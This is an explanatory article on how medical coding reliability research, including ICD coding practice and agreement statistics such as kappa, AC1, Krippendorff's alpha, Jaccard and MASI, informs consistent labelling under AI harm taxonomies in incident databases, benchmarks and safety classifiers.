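# What medical coding reliability research teaches about consistent AI harm taxonomies

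## What is medical coding, and what does it have in common with labelling AI harms?

Medical coding means translating a patient's record into standard codes for diagnoses, causes and procedures. The diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains and countries adapt; the American version is ICD-10-CM. Trained coders must follow an official manual when they choose and order the codes. Insurers, statistical offices and researchers depend on these codes, so health researchers have spent decades measuring how often two coders give the same record the same codes.

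People and software now label AI harms in a similar way. They sort reported accidents and the texts that AI models produce using a harm taxonomy, which is a defined set of categories for the harms that AI systems cause or could cause. Typical categories are discrimination, physical injury and loss of privacy. These taxonomies are new, and there is much less evidence on whether two labellers apply them the same way than there is for medical coding.

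### From a hospital stay to a list of codes

A hospital stay produces a record that includes admission notes, test results, daily entries by doctors and nurses, and a discharge summary. A coder, who usually had no part in the patient's care, reads it after the patient has left. American coders work under the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), issued by the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) together with another federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). The edition in force since October 2026 is 121 pages long, and federal law requires hospitals to follow it.

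Coders find a code in two steps. They look up the doctor's term in the Alphabetic Index, a list of conditions with a code beside each, and then check that code in the Tabular List, which lists the complete codes by chapter with notes on what each one covers. They need both steps because the index often gives only the first part of a code, and CMS and NCHS warn in their rules for outpatient care that coders who start in the Tabular List will make errors.

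The Tabular List is a tree with 22 chapters at the top, most of them for a body system or a kind of condition. The chapters divide into categories of three characters, then subcategories of four or five, then full codes of up to seven. In the code S72.141D, for example, the S means an injury, and S72 means a fracture of the thigh bone. The remaining characters add that the break is near the hip, that the bone has shifted, that it is the right leg, and that the patient is back for later care of a closed fracture that is healing normally. Coders must report the full code, not just the category. Two coders can agree on the chapter and the category and still disagree on the full code, so a study's figure for agreement depends on which level it compares.

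Records are often vaguer than the codes. If a doctor has diagnosed pneumonia but not determined its type, the coder uses an "unspecified" code instead of guessing. If two entries in the record conflict, the coder is supposed to ask the doctor.

A patient might arrive with both pneumonia and heart failure and be treated for both from the first day. Pneumonia is in the respiratory chapter, whose codes begin with J, and heart failure is in the circulatory chapter, whose codes begin with I. The coder records both and lists one first as the principal diagnosis, which is roughly the condition found to be chiefly responsible for the admission. The other is a secondary diagnosis, meaning any other condition that affected the patient's care during the stay, for instance by requiring treatment or tests or by keeping the patient in hospital longer. An old illness with no bearing on the stay gets no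 code. The coder also marks whether the patient already had each condition on admission. This patient had both, so timing does not help decide which goes first.

The order of the codes can affect both payment and research. Hospitals put the codes on their claims for payment, and for much American hospital care the codes largely determine the payment group (diagnosis-related group, or DRG), a class of stays that are all paid at the same rate. The hospital can therefore receive different amounts for the same week of care depending on whether pneumonia or heart failure is listed first. Government agencies count the codes to track how common diseases are. Researchers search them to find patients, such as everyone in a region hospitalized with heart failure. A researcher who searches only principal diagnoses will miss whichever of this patient's two conditions was listed second.

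### Three places where AI harms get labels

Incident databases collect accounts of things that have already gone wrong, and the best-known public one is probably the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Human editors assemble each record from news articles, court filings and other public documents, and write a summary of about 500 characters.

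Sorting the incidents by kind of harm is a separate job, and outside groups supply the categories. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three sets of categories, each the responsibility of its contributors. One comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the procedure in the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, two annotators classified each incident independently, and peer review followed. CSET covered nearly 300 incidents this way between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. Later, in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) used a language model to process the reports in the whole database and rate the severity of each incident's harm in ten categories.

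Hazard lists, by contrast, are used to test models. A hazard is a possible source of harm, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, has twelve hazard categories, among them violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and self-harm. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the technical report on the benchmark's first full version, contracted suppliers wrote 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for the official test, each meant to elicit one particular hazard from a chatbot. A group of language models then classifies every reply as violating the standard or not. Human raters labelled only a sample of replies, with three raters deciding each label by majority, and the developers used those labels to tune the classifying models.

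A safety classifier is a model that checks text while an AI product is in use, deciding whether it breaks a safety policy and which category it falls under. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the chip company NVIDIA. It labels a user's request and the model's answer "safe" or "unsafe" and, if asked, lists the categories violated. Software assigns these labels, but it was trained partly on human judgements, since NVIDIA's own annotators labelled the images in its training data.

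According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier is never given the written policy. People label thousands of examples under the policy, and the classifier infers the policy's boundaries from those examples. The newer gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy itself as an input, along with the text to be classified. A traditional classifier is like a medical coder who has studied many coded charts but never opened the coding manual, while the newer models are like a coder who has the manual on the desk. For AI labels, the equivalent of the manual is usually called a codebook.

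### Where the two tasks match

Suppose that an employer's hiring tool rejects applicants of one ethnic group and also exposes their files to outsiders. Of the ten harm categories that Mylius used, "differential treatment" and "privacy infringement" both plainly apply, and "human/civil rights" arguably does too. Like the patient with two illnesses, the case needs several labels, and a scheme that permits only one will lose information. (How the files got out matters as well. Atherton and McGregor place a data leak outside the database's scope if ordinary access controls failed and no AI component caused it. So let the tool itself have sent the files out.)

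A chart in which each incident appears once needs one main label per incident. Someone has to decide whether the hiring case is chiefly about discrimination or privacy, much as the coder has to choose pneumonia or heart failure as the principal diagnosis. AI schemes handle this differently. CSET's form asks about unequal treatment and violations of rights in separate fields, so an annotator could answer yes to both without ranking them. AILuminate fixes the category in advance. Its human raters decide only whether a reply is unacceptable under any heading, and the scoring then files each violation under the hazard for which the supplier wrote the prompt. *AILuminate* lists this as a limitation of the benchmark, with the example of a reply that endorses violent crime against a certain race and so belongs under both hate and violent crimes.

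Both fields also have trouble distinguishing sibling categories, which are adjacent categories under the same parent, such as hate speech and harassment. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), an audit of 17 safety taxonomies, reproduces OpenAI's definitions for two such categories.

 

*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* describes "hate/threatening" as hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm towards the targeted group, and "harassment/threatening" as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm towards any target. A threat against one person that insults their religion seems to fit both. The respiratory chapter of the ICD also has closely related categories, including pneumonia, acute bronchitis and unspecified infection of the lower airways, and a coder reading a hurried note about a "chest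 infection" could struggle to choose between them.

### Consistent labels can be wrong

Reliability means that a second labeller, or the same one on another day, would assign the same label. Validity means that the label is correct. Suppose a doctor mistakes a patient's blood clot in the lung for pneumonia, and nobody notices. If two coders then read the record and both assign a pneumonia code, they agree perfectly on a label that is wrong.

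Neither coder has broken a rule. Under CMS and NCHS guidelines, a doctor's statement that a condition exists is enough to assign the code, and coders are not to base it on the clinical criteria behind the diagnosis. So a code can match the record even if it is wrong about the patient, and an auditor who compares codes with records would pass this one. Reliability still matters because, where only one code can be right, two coders who disagree can't both be right. Low agreement therefore limits how valid the codes can be, though high agreement doesn't guarantee that they are valid.

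### Where the comparison is loose

Medical coders work from better evidence than incident editors do. A doctor who is legally accountable for the diagnosis wrote all or much of the record, and the coder can ask that doctor what an entry means. Editors of the AI Incident Database work from whatever has become public, and they record allegations without judging whether they are true. In the hiring case, the first article might rely on the accounts of rejected applicants, the employer might deny everything, and the company might never release the logs that could settle the matter. For such cases, CSET instructed annotators to mark discrimination only on clear evidence and to choose "unsure" when accounts conflicted. Two careful annotators might still disagree about how much a newspaper story proves, and a clearer definition of discrimination would not resolve that disagreement.

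Medical coding and AI harm labelling also differ in how cases are selected. Hospitals code practically every inpatient stay, whereas an incident database contains only what someone reported and an editor found. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting to be over-represented. Even perfectly consistent labels would therefore not show how common each harm is.

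This weakness mostly affects incident databases. A safety classifier or benchmark rater works directly from the text that needs a label, while a medical coder has only what others wrote about the patient. The classifier or rater may still lack context, such as who is asking and why.

The comparison has another weakness, which affects all three settings. Whether a patient has pneumonia is mostly a question of fact that a scan or laboratory test can often answer, but no such test exists for hate. Singh and colleagues observe that what counts as harmful varies significantly with where a system is used, and that harm categories have no community-wide standard, so each dataset and classifier brings its own. *AILuminate* acknowledges that its prompts and guidelines follow American cultural norms, and it lets testers drop the sexual content category when such content is an intended feature of the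 product.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, go further and accept that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. They think it may even be useful to have several taxonomies side by side, because each can be used to answer a different question about an incident. Medicine has disputed diagnoses too, so the contrast is one of degree, but it affects how to interpret a disagreement. When two coders disagree about the patient with pneumonia and heart failure, the likely causes are a slip, a vague record or an unclear rule. Two annotators who disagree about whether the hiring tool violated civil rights may have read the same article with equal care and hold different views of what civil rights require. A codebook that specifies one of those views can make the annotators agree, but their agreement doesn't show that it was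 a good view to choose.

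## How is agreement measured when a case can carry several codes?

Inter-coder agreement is how often coders working independently give a case the same code or codes. If every case gets exactly one code, researchers can calculate percent agreement by dividing the number of cases on which two coders chose the same code by the total number of cases. If a case can get several codes, researchers either check for each code whether both coders made the same yes-or-no decision, or compare the full sets of codes that the coders assigned. The same pair of coders can have very good agreement by one method and mediocre agreement by the other.

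### One label at a time

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether a rare label applies to each. Both apply it to 2 incidents, neither applies it to 92, and each applies it to 3 that the other does not. They agree on 94 incidents, so percent agreement is 94%.

This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the label is rare. Each coder used it on 5 incidents in 100. If both had assigned it at random at that rate, they would both have applied it to about 0.25% of incidents (0.05 × 0.05) and both withheld it from about 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), so they would have agreed on about 90.5% of incidents by chance.

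Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes this luck out. Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories*, give the formula as

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The top of the fraction is how far the coders got beyond chance, and the bottom is how far they could have got. Here kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. For larger groups of coders there is Fleiss' kappa, which uses the share of all possible pairs of coders who agree on each case.

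Kappa is low in this example because the label is rare. The coders would be expected to agree on 90.5% of incidents by chance, which leaves only 9.5 percentage points for agreement beyond chance, and their six disagreements remove 6 of those. If the label had applied to about half the incidents, with the same six disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.88.

Real data show the same effect. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label 300 records of AI incidents by how companies, courts and others responded, using 32 labels. On the label for court and police action, which both annotators applied to 50 records, they agreed 97% of the time and kappa was 0.91. They also agreed 97% of the time on the label for conflict-of-interest protections, but kappa was 0.17. Both annotators applied that label to one record,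 and just one of the two applied it to each of nine others.

A label that fits almost every case causes the same trouble, because coders can agree by chance that it applies. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for two equally skilled evaluators as a condition becomes more common. The distortion is visible once the condition affects more than about 60% of cases.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa, and Moons and Vandervieren set out both positions. Kilem Gwet, a statistician, objects that the formula for chance agreement uses all the ratings, as if coders had made every one at random, which is plainly untrue. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach when nearly all the cases are alike. Their reply fits a distinction some health researchers draw between "agreement", which is how often the codes match, and "reliability",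 which is how well the coding tells cases apart. If 92 incidents in 100 are clear negatives, the coders have little opportunity to show they can tell positives from negatives.

For harm labels, Kraemer's side seems to have the stronger argument. People usually use a rare label to find the few incidents that carry it. In the example, at least one coder applied the label to eight incidents, but both applied it to only two of them. A kappa of 0.37 reflects that disagreement much better than 94% agreement does. But this kappa is unstable. If one coder had also applied the label to one of the three incidents that only the other had labeled, kappa would have risen to 0.52.

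### What AC1 and alpha change

Gwet's own statistic, AC1, has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no label, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of cases to which the coders apply the label. This peaks at 0.5 when p is 0.5 and falls towards zero as the label becomes rare. Gwet reasons that coders guess only on the cases they find hard. In the worked example, p is 0.05, chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.93.

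Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the average disagreement between coders on the same case and De is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of case. Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing data, and researchers can choose how much weight each kind of disagreement gets. It makes no special adjustment for rare labels. With two coders and a yes-or-no label, it almost equals kappa.

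The table gives the scores for 100 incidents in three situations: the rare label from the example, a common label with the same number of disagreements, and a rare label that the two coders never apply to the same incident. In each row, the incidents that only one coder labelled are split evenly between the two coders.

| Both apply it | Only one applies it | Neither applies it | Percent agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
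|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 92 | 94% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 47 | 6 | 47 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90% | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

The bottom row is a good reason not to report AC1 alone for rare harms. The coders never apply the label to the same incident, yet AC1 is 0.89 because they agree on 90 incidents to which the label obviously doesn't apply.

Researchers often translate such scores into words. On the usual scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, a kappa of up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They offered the scale as a useful guide but acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out. The label also depends on the statistic. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1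 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters diagnosing a personality disorder scored 0.565 on kappa ("moderate") and 0.757 on AC1 ("substantial") from the same ratings. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* concludes that the scale is inappropriate for AC1 because values of the two statistics are not comparable. "Substantial agreement" on a harm taxonomy could therefore reflect the coders' consistency, the choice of statistic or the mix of cases.

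### Comparing sets of labels

The hiring tool described earlier rejects applicants of one ethnic group and exposes their files. One coder marks it "discrimination, privacy" and the other only "discrimination".

The strictest measure is exact match, which gives a point only if the two sets are identical, so this pair scores 0. Exact match gives the same score to coders who differ on one label out of five and coders who share no labels.

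The Jaccard index gives partial credit when two coders agree on some labels but not all. It is the number of labels that both coders chose divided by the number of different labels that either chose. If both coders choose the same label and one of them also chooses a second, the index is 0.5.

The linguist Rebecca Passonneau developed a measure called MASI that also accounts for how the sets differ. *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) uses it to measure agreement among annotators who had marked units of meaning in summaries of documents. MASI multiplies the Jaccard index by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one set contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but each has an item the other lacks, and by 0 if they share nothing. The first coder's set contains the second's, so the similarity is 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.33, and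 the MASI distance is 1 − 0.33, or 0.67.

The extra factor separates omissions from conflicts. Suppose one coder had marked "discrimination, privacy, civil rights" and the other "discrimination, privacy, financial loss". They share two labels out of four, so the Jaccard index is again 0.5, but the MASI similarity falls to 0.17 because each coder marked a harm that the other left out. The fractions rest only on a judgement that a conflict is twice as bad as an omission.

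Hospital researchers arrived at a set measure of their own. Stausberg and Lehmann (2005), in *Kodierübungen im Medizinstudium*, had 118 German medical students code lists of diagnoses from 15 kidney patients, with several students assigned to each patient. For two coders and one patient they compute

P = n0 / (n0 + n1 + n2)

where n0 is the number of codes the coders share, n1 the number that only one coder assigned and n2 the number that only the other assigned. If the coders share three codes and have two and four codes of their own, P is 3/9. With more than two coders, Stausberg and Lehmann average P over every pair who coded the patient. The average over all patients is the measure they call p(om). P is the Jaccard index under another name, and if every patient has just one code, p(om) turns into percent agreement.

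p(om) does not correct for chance agreement, but medical coding hardly needs that correction. The German version of the ICD that the students used had 12,401 codes, so two people choosing at random would almost never pick the same one. Stausberg and Lehmann note that, for a single main diagnosis, kappa is then practically equal to percent agreement. The correction matters more for an AI harm taxonomy with ten categories, especially if one or two of them fit most incidents.

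Agreement between sets of codes can also be corrected for chance. Moons and Vandervieren describe a 1981 method by Mezzich and colleagues that uses the kappa formula. Observed agreement (Po) is the average overlap between coders on the same case, and chance agreement (Pe) is the average overlap between all the label sets in the study, paired regardless of case. If coders overlap by 0.68 on average and label sets picked at random overlap by 0.20, the corrected score is 0.60. If the random sets overlap by 0.50 because nearly every case is marked "discrimination", the score falls to 0.36. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance on the same principle when used with the Jaccard or MASI distance.

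The choice of measure matters a good deal. Popchanovska and colleagues published several measures for the same two annotators and 300 records. The label sets matched exactly for 27% of records. The Jaccard index averaged 0.68 when each record had equal weight. It was 0.66 when they pooled all the labels first (931 shared out of 1,417), which gives more weight to records with many labels. Kappa, calculated from the average Po and the average Pe of the 32 labels, was 0.76.

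Kappa comes out highest here partly because it counts labels that both annotators left out as agreement. With 32 labels and only a few of them on each record, most of the yes-or-no comparisons are joint omissions. Moons and Vandervieren extend Fleiss' kappa to several labels per case, and their statistic also weights joint omissions and joint selections equally. They call this a philosophical premise and tell users to consider whether it suits their purpose. If coders work through a form and consider every category in turn, a shared "no" is a real decision. If they write down whatever comes to mind, a shared "no" may only mean that neither thought of the category, so the Jaccard index is the safer choice.

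None of these set measures accounts for the order of the codes. Two medical coders who list pneumonia and heart failure in opposite orders get a perfect Jaccard score, even though the order may change the hospital's payment. In 1980, Kraemer proposed a measure for ranked lists that correlates the two coders' rankings and gives all the unused categories the same low rank. But with ten categories and two in use, swapping the order only lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.98, because the coders still agree about the eight categories they left out. It seems better to score the main label separately, with ordinary percent agreement and kappa.

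### The level of the hierarchy

One coder might write S72.141D for a broken right thigh bone while another writes S72.142D, the code for the same fracture in the left leg. This counts as a disagreement if a study compares full codes, but as an agreement if it compares only categories.

*Comparison of ICD coding between mortality statistics and study-intern retrospective re-coding* shows how much measured agreement depends on what counts as a match. It sets 406 official cause-of-death codes beside the codes that a research team assigned to the same deaths. The two sources matched completely for 53.9% of deaths. Another 10.3% differed only in the fourth character, so agreement on the three-character category was about 64%. Agreement between the same codes rises to about 69% if codes in the same group of diagnoses count as a match, and to about 82% if codes in the same chapter do. The study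 also reports a weighted kappa of 0.67, which gives partial credit for near misses.

The increase in agreement from full codes to chapters can be larger when a case carries a set of codes. The students' p(om) was 0.46 for full codes and 0.87 for chapters, where each chapter counted once even if several of a student's codes fell in it.

Chance agreement also grows as the categories get broader. *Coding reliability and agreement of international classification of disease, 10th revision (ICD-10)*, Peng, Eastwood and colleagues' audit of Canadian emergency departments, reports 86.5% agreement on the three-character category and a kappa of 0.86, so correcting for chance changed almost nothing. *Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany* (2010) reports that two offices coding the same 372 death certificates agreed on the chapter 78.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.69. Chance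 agreement is higher at this level because there are few chapters and some contain a large share of all deaths.

Merging hate speech and harassment into one category called "abusive speech" could raise a harm taxonomy's agreement score by removing disagreements about which of the two applies, even though coders would be no better at telling them apart. An agreement score for a taxonomy with 6 broad categories is therefore a poor guide to how consistently coders would apply one with 60 narrow categories.

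Moons and Vandervieren's statistic measures agreement at several levels of a taxonomy at once. It assesses a subcategory only among coders who chose its parent, since the others could not select it. It also gives each subcategory a weight based on how often coders could select it. Without these weights, one disagreement about a subcategory that came up only once could pull down the score for the whole taxonomy.

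### How the study design moves the figure

In blind double coding, two people label the same cases without seeing each other's choices. Popchanovska and colleagues used this method and also hid the labels that a language model had already assigned. This design comes closest to testing whether a second coder would choose the same label unaided.

Many organisations use review instead, in which a second person sees both the case and the first person's code, and corrects the code if necessary. The reviewer decides whether the code is acceptable, which is an easier test to pass than whether they would have chosen it themselves. If hate and harassment are both defensible codes for a message, a reviewer may approve either one, but a second coder who can't see the first code would choose the same one only some of the time. Review therefore tends to produce higher agreement, and the difference should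 be greatest where categories overlap.

In most of the hospitals in Peng and colleagues' audit, students training as coders recoded the records, and experienced coordinators then checked the students' work. When a student and the hospital disagreed, the coordinators tended to side with the student. The students may have been right, but the coordinators may also have been influenced by seeing the students' codes. There is no way to tell without a blind second reading by the coordinators.

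Coders can also be kept from seeing what their labels will lead to. Moons and Vandervieren developed their statistic for a study of mathematics exams, in which teachers ticked comments on each answer and a computer turned the ticks into a grade. Only some of the teachers could see the grade. It was hidden from the others because earlier research had shown that judges often change which criteria they tick if the resulting grade doesn't match their overall impression. An incident coder who can see a severity score change with each label may well adjust the labels in the same way.

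Comparing coders' labels with an agreed answer key instead measures how often coders find the labels that an authority considers correct. The usual statistics are sensitivity, the share of the key's labels that the coder also assigned, and positive predictive value, the share of the coder's labels that are in the key. Peng and colleagues treated the auditors' codes as the key. For unspecified pneumonia, the auditors used the code 17 times and the hospitals 20 times, with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a positive predictive value of 0.75. These two values would have been swapped if the hospitals' codes had been the key, so the calculation does not show that the auditors were right.

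The value of an answer key thus depends on who made it. In Stausberg and Lehmann's study, the first author alone made the key. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* describes an exam in a Chinese pilot of the newer ICD-11, for which two coders set the answers and a third settled their disagreements. They also accepted alternative codes for some cases. Accepting alternatives would make sense for harm labels too, because otherwise a coder whose reasonable reading of a disputed case differs from the key gets the same mark as one who misread it.

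Agreement can also depend on the material being coded. Stausberg and Lehmann's students worked from lists of diagnoses, so they never had to find them in a full record. Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators likewise saw short statements that a language model had extracted from news articles, so they could not disagree about what the articles meant. That study's sample was also deliberately rich in rare labels, with most labels appearing on 10 to 50 of the 300 records. This gives more evidence about each label, but kappa depends on how common a label is, so the scores might be different in an ordinary run of incidents.

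### What a reliability report should contain

A reliability report for a multi-label taxonomy should give a score for every label, along with the label's frequency. An overall average can hide a label that raters apply inconsistently. *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners’ free-text diagnoses* covers 105 diagnostic codes, and raw agreement was above 0.98 for all of them except "no diagnosis". Kappa was at least 0.81 for 69 codes and between 0.61 and 0.81 for 28 more, which leaves eight below 0.61. For its most reliable codes, the study lists each kappa beside the number of times each rater used the code, so readers can see how much evidence supports the score.

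Publishing four counts for each label is better still: cases where both coders applied it, only the first did, only the second did, and neither did. Popchanovska and colleagues do this for all 32 of their labels. Readers who prefer AC1 to kappa, or want to ignore cases where neither coder applied the label, can then calculate their preferred agreement figure without asking for the data.

The report also needs a measure that compares whole sets of codes, because scores for single labels don't show how often coders get a whole case right. The Jaccard index is the easiest to interpret, and the share of exact matches is a useful addition. If the taxonomy has a main label, that label needs its own score. Researchers should report the level of the hierarchy at which they compared codes for each score, and ideally give results for both broad and narrow categories.

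Finally, researchers should report whether the coders were blind to each other's labels, what material the coders saw, how the cases were chosen and, if there was an answer key, who wrote it. They should also state the intended use of the labels, since Passonneau argues that how much agreement is enough depends on what people will do with the data. Scattered disagreements that roughly cancel out are tolerable when someone is counting incidents per year, but not when a company suspends a user's account because of one label.

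## How often do trained coders agree on the same record?

When two trained coders code the same hospital record, they choose a main diagnosis in the same three-character category about 80% of the time. Some studies have found agreement below 50% on full codes. Agreement also varies widely between hospitals and between diseases.

### Three groups of German coders

The 118 medical students Stausberg and Lehmann tested were one of three groups in a larger German experiment. In the other two groups, 27 medical managers from hospitals coded 34 discharge letters, and 13 coding specialists coded 12 letters. A discharge letter is the hospital's written account of a finished stay, so these two groups had to find the diagnoses in running text before coding them.

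Pairs of specialists chose the same full code for the principal diagnosis in 46.8% of comparisons (kappa 0.42), and pairs of managers did so in 29.2% (kappa 0.27). At chapter level the groups were almost equal, with 80.8% agreement for the specialists (kappa 0.72) and 78.3% for the managers (kappa 0.71). In about two thirds of the comparisons where the full codes differed, both coders had still chosen the same chapter.

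The specialists' lead on full codes may reflect their training. But the two groups coded different numbers of letters, and with only 12 letters, one or two hard ones could shift the result.

The managers agreed even less on the full set of diagnoses. Their p(om), the average overlap between two coders' sets, was 0.21 for full codes. The students were beginners but had the best results of the three groups, with a p(om) of 0.46, probably because they worked from ready-made lists of diagnoses instead of letters. Even so, only 59.3% of their full codes matched the answer key.

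### Routine records coded a second time

Most of the other evidence comes from reabstraction, in which a second coder codes a stored record from scratch and researchers compare the new codes with the original ones. This method tests the codes hospitals actually submitted, and the second coder usually works from the whole record.

In the United States, reabstractors recoded a national sample of 7,050 hospital records from 1985. Their principal diagnosis matched the hospital's in 78.2% of cases, counting only the first three digits of the code. Studies from the 1970s had found 73.2% agreement in 1977. In October 1983, Medicare began to pay hospitals according to payment groups based on the codes, which gave hospitals a reason to code more carefully, but nobody can tell from two points in time whether this caused the improvement. Accuracy in 1985 also varied substantially by condition. Hospitals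 coded all the major surgical procedures in the analysis accurately, but only some of the diagnoses.

Peng and colleagues found higher agreement in their audit of 1,636 visits to 11 Canadian emergency departments. The auditors and the hospitals gave the same three-character category in 86.5% of cases and the same four-character code in 82.2%. Four-character agreement ranged from 57.9% at the worst hospital to 93.4% at the best, and was 91.1% across the Calgary hospitals but 68.6% across those in Edmonton. Part of the gap between the cities may come from the auditors, because a single coding coordinator recoded all the Calgary records, while students did the first recoding everywhere else.

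A nurse and a coding specialist then sorted the Canadian disagreements by kind. In 23.6% of them, the two coders had used different codes for the same condition, such as "chest pain, unspecified" and "other chest pain". In another 20.9%, the conditions were similar but not identical, and often one code was more specific than the other. The coders had recorded completely different conditions in only 16.5%. Many of these disagreements would not affect a count of patients with chest pain, but they would matter in a study of one particular kind of chest pain.

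For comparison, Peng and colleagues cite an audit of hospital coding in the Australian state of Victoria by Henderson, Shepheard and Sundararajan (2006). Coders there agreed on the principal diagnosis about 86% of the time at three characters of the code and 80.3% at four. Agreement was lower for Canadian hospital inpatients, at about 77% for three characters. Peng and colleagues think inpatient records are harder to code because the care is more complex and staff document more of it.

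Intensive care is an extreme case of this, since patients often have several grave conditions at once. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, an outside physician recoded the records and found the same total number of diagnoses as the first physician. Their agreement on which codes to use was mostly only moderate, including on the principal diagnosis. Checking only the number of labels per case would not have revealed this disagreement. An AI incident project could miss the same problem if it reports that its annotators each assigned about two harms per incident but does not compare the harms.

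British researchers have mostly measured accuracy by checking the hospital's codes against the patient's notes. *Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (2012) covers 32 British studies, of which 25 used patients' notes and seven used clinical registries. Median accuracy for diagnoses was 80.3%, and the middle half of the results ran from 63.3% to 94.1%. For the main diagnosis, the median rose from 73.8% to 96.0% after 2002, when Payment by Results began to tie hospitals' income to the work they recorded. The earlier and later studies used different records, so some of the rise may come from differences in the hospitals and diseases studied.

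The British review concludes that routine codes are now good enough for research and management decisions. The German experiment led to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the ICD needs drastic simplification before its codes can give a valid picture of health care. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because many research uses need only a broad diagnosis, and the German coders also did reasonably well on broad diagnoses.

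### Coding in general practice

A much larger German study covered 8,877 patients of 209 general practitioners. The doctors described each patient's problems in ordinary words, and two raters independently assigned ICD-10 codes to the descriptions. For chronic problems, average kappa was 0.69 for chapters, 0.43 for three-character categories and 0.20 for full codes. For new problems, it was slightly lower at every level, with 0.17 for full codes.

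The kappa of 0.20 is far lower than the 0.82 for four-character codes in the Canadian emergency departments, but the two numbers do not measure quite the same thing. *Inter-rater reliability of the ICPC-2 in a German general practice setting* (Frese, Herrmann and colleagues, 2012) used the same patients to test another coding system and explains its method in more detail. It calculated a separate kappa for every code and averaged them. The ICD-10 figures appear to be averages of the same kind. If one rater uses a code once and the other never does, that code's kappa is 0, and it counts as much in the average as the kappa for a code that both raters used 500 times. The Canadian audit calculated one kappa across all the records, so common diagnoses dominated it.

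Many codes in the German data were rare. Frese and colleagues report that the raters needed 468 codes for 5,573 new problems, or about 12 problems per code. The low average therefore shows that coders were unreliable on the typical code, which is a rare one, but not that they were unreliable on the typical patient. A harm taxonomy can produce the same contrast if a few harms account for most incidents, so anyone comparing two published kappas should first check whether each is an average over labels or a single figure for all cases.

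The other coding system was the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), which is designed for general practice and has 1,366 possible codes. Two general practitioners without special training in ICPC-2 did the coding. For agreement on the chapter, kappa averaged 0.80 for new problems and 0.89 for chronic ones. For single codes, it averaged 0.48 and 0.53, well above the ICD-10 results. Frese and colleagues are cautious about the comparison because the two systems have very different structures. They call ICPC-2 only "slightly more reliable" and conclude that it could not replace the ICD-10.

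Coders can do much better than this with a list made for the purpose. *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners’ free-text diagnoses* describes a Swiss framework of 105 codes, with a kappa above 0.8 for most codes. Two physicians coded 26,980 lines of text from the diagnosis lists of 27 general practitioners. Most of the codes were broad. "Dorsopathies", for instance, covered every kind of back problem. The researchers had first tried a list of 115 codes on a tenth of the lines, then merged redundant codes and dropped unused ones. Developers of an AI codebook could do the same with little effort, although they should run the final test on incidents not used in the revision.

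### Causes of injury and death

Injury codes are perhaps the medical codes most similar to AI incident labels, because some of them describe how the harm happened, such as a fall or an assault. A review of hospital coding for causes of injury found only five studies that had recoded the records. Coders agreed on the exact code about 64% of the time and on broader groups of codes about 85%.

All five studies used the ICD's ninth revision. *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes* (Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 studies of the tenth revision, covering codes for both injuries and their causes. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.67 and ranged from 0.48 to 0.93. The average is only a rough guide because it gives every study equal weight, whether the study had tens of patients or thousands.

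Death certificates are much shorter than hospital records, but they can leave more to interpretation. The two German offices in *Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany* chose the same three-character code for only 56% of deaths. A certificate can list several conditions, and the office has to work out which one started the chain of events that led to death.

### Early results for ICD-11

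ICD-11, the newest version of the classification, lets coders combine a stem code for the condition with further codes for details such as its cause or the side of the body. China tried out ICD-11 in 59 hospitals, and *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* reports how consistently coders applied it.

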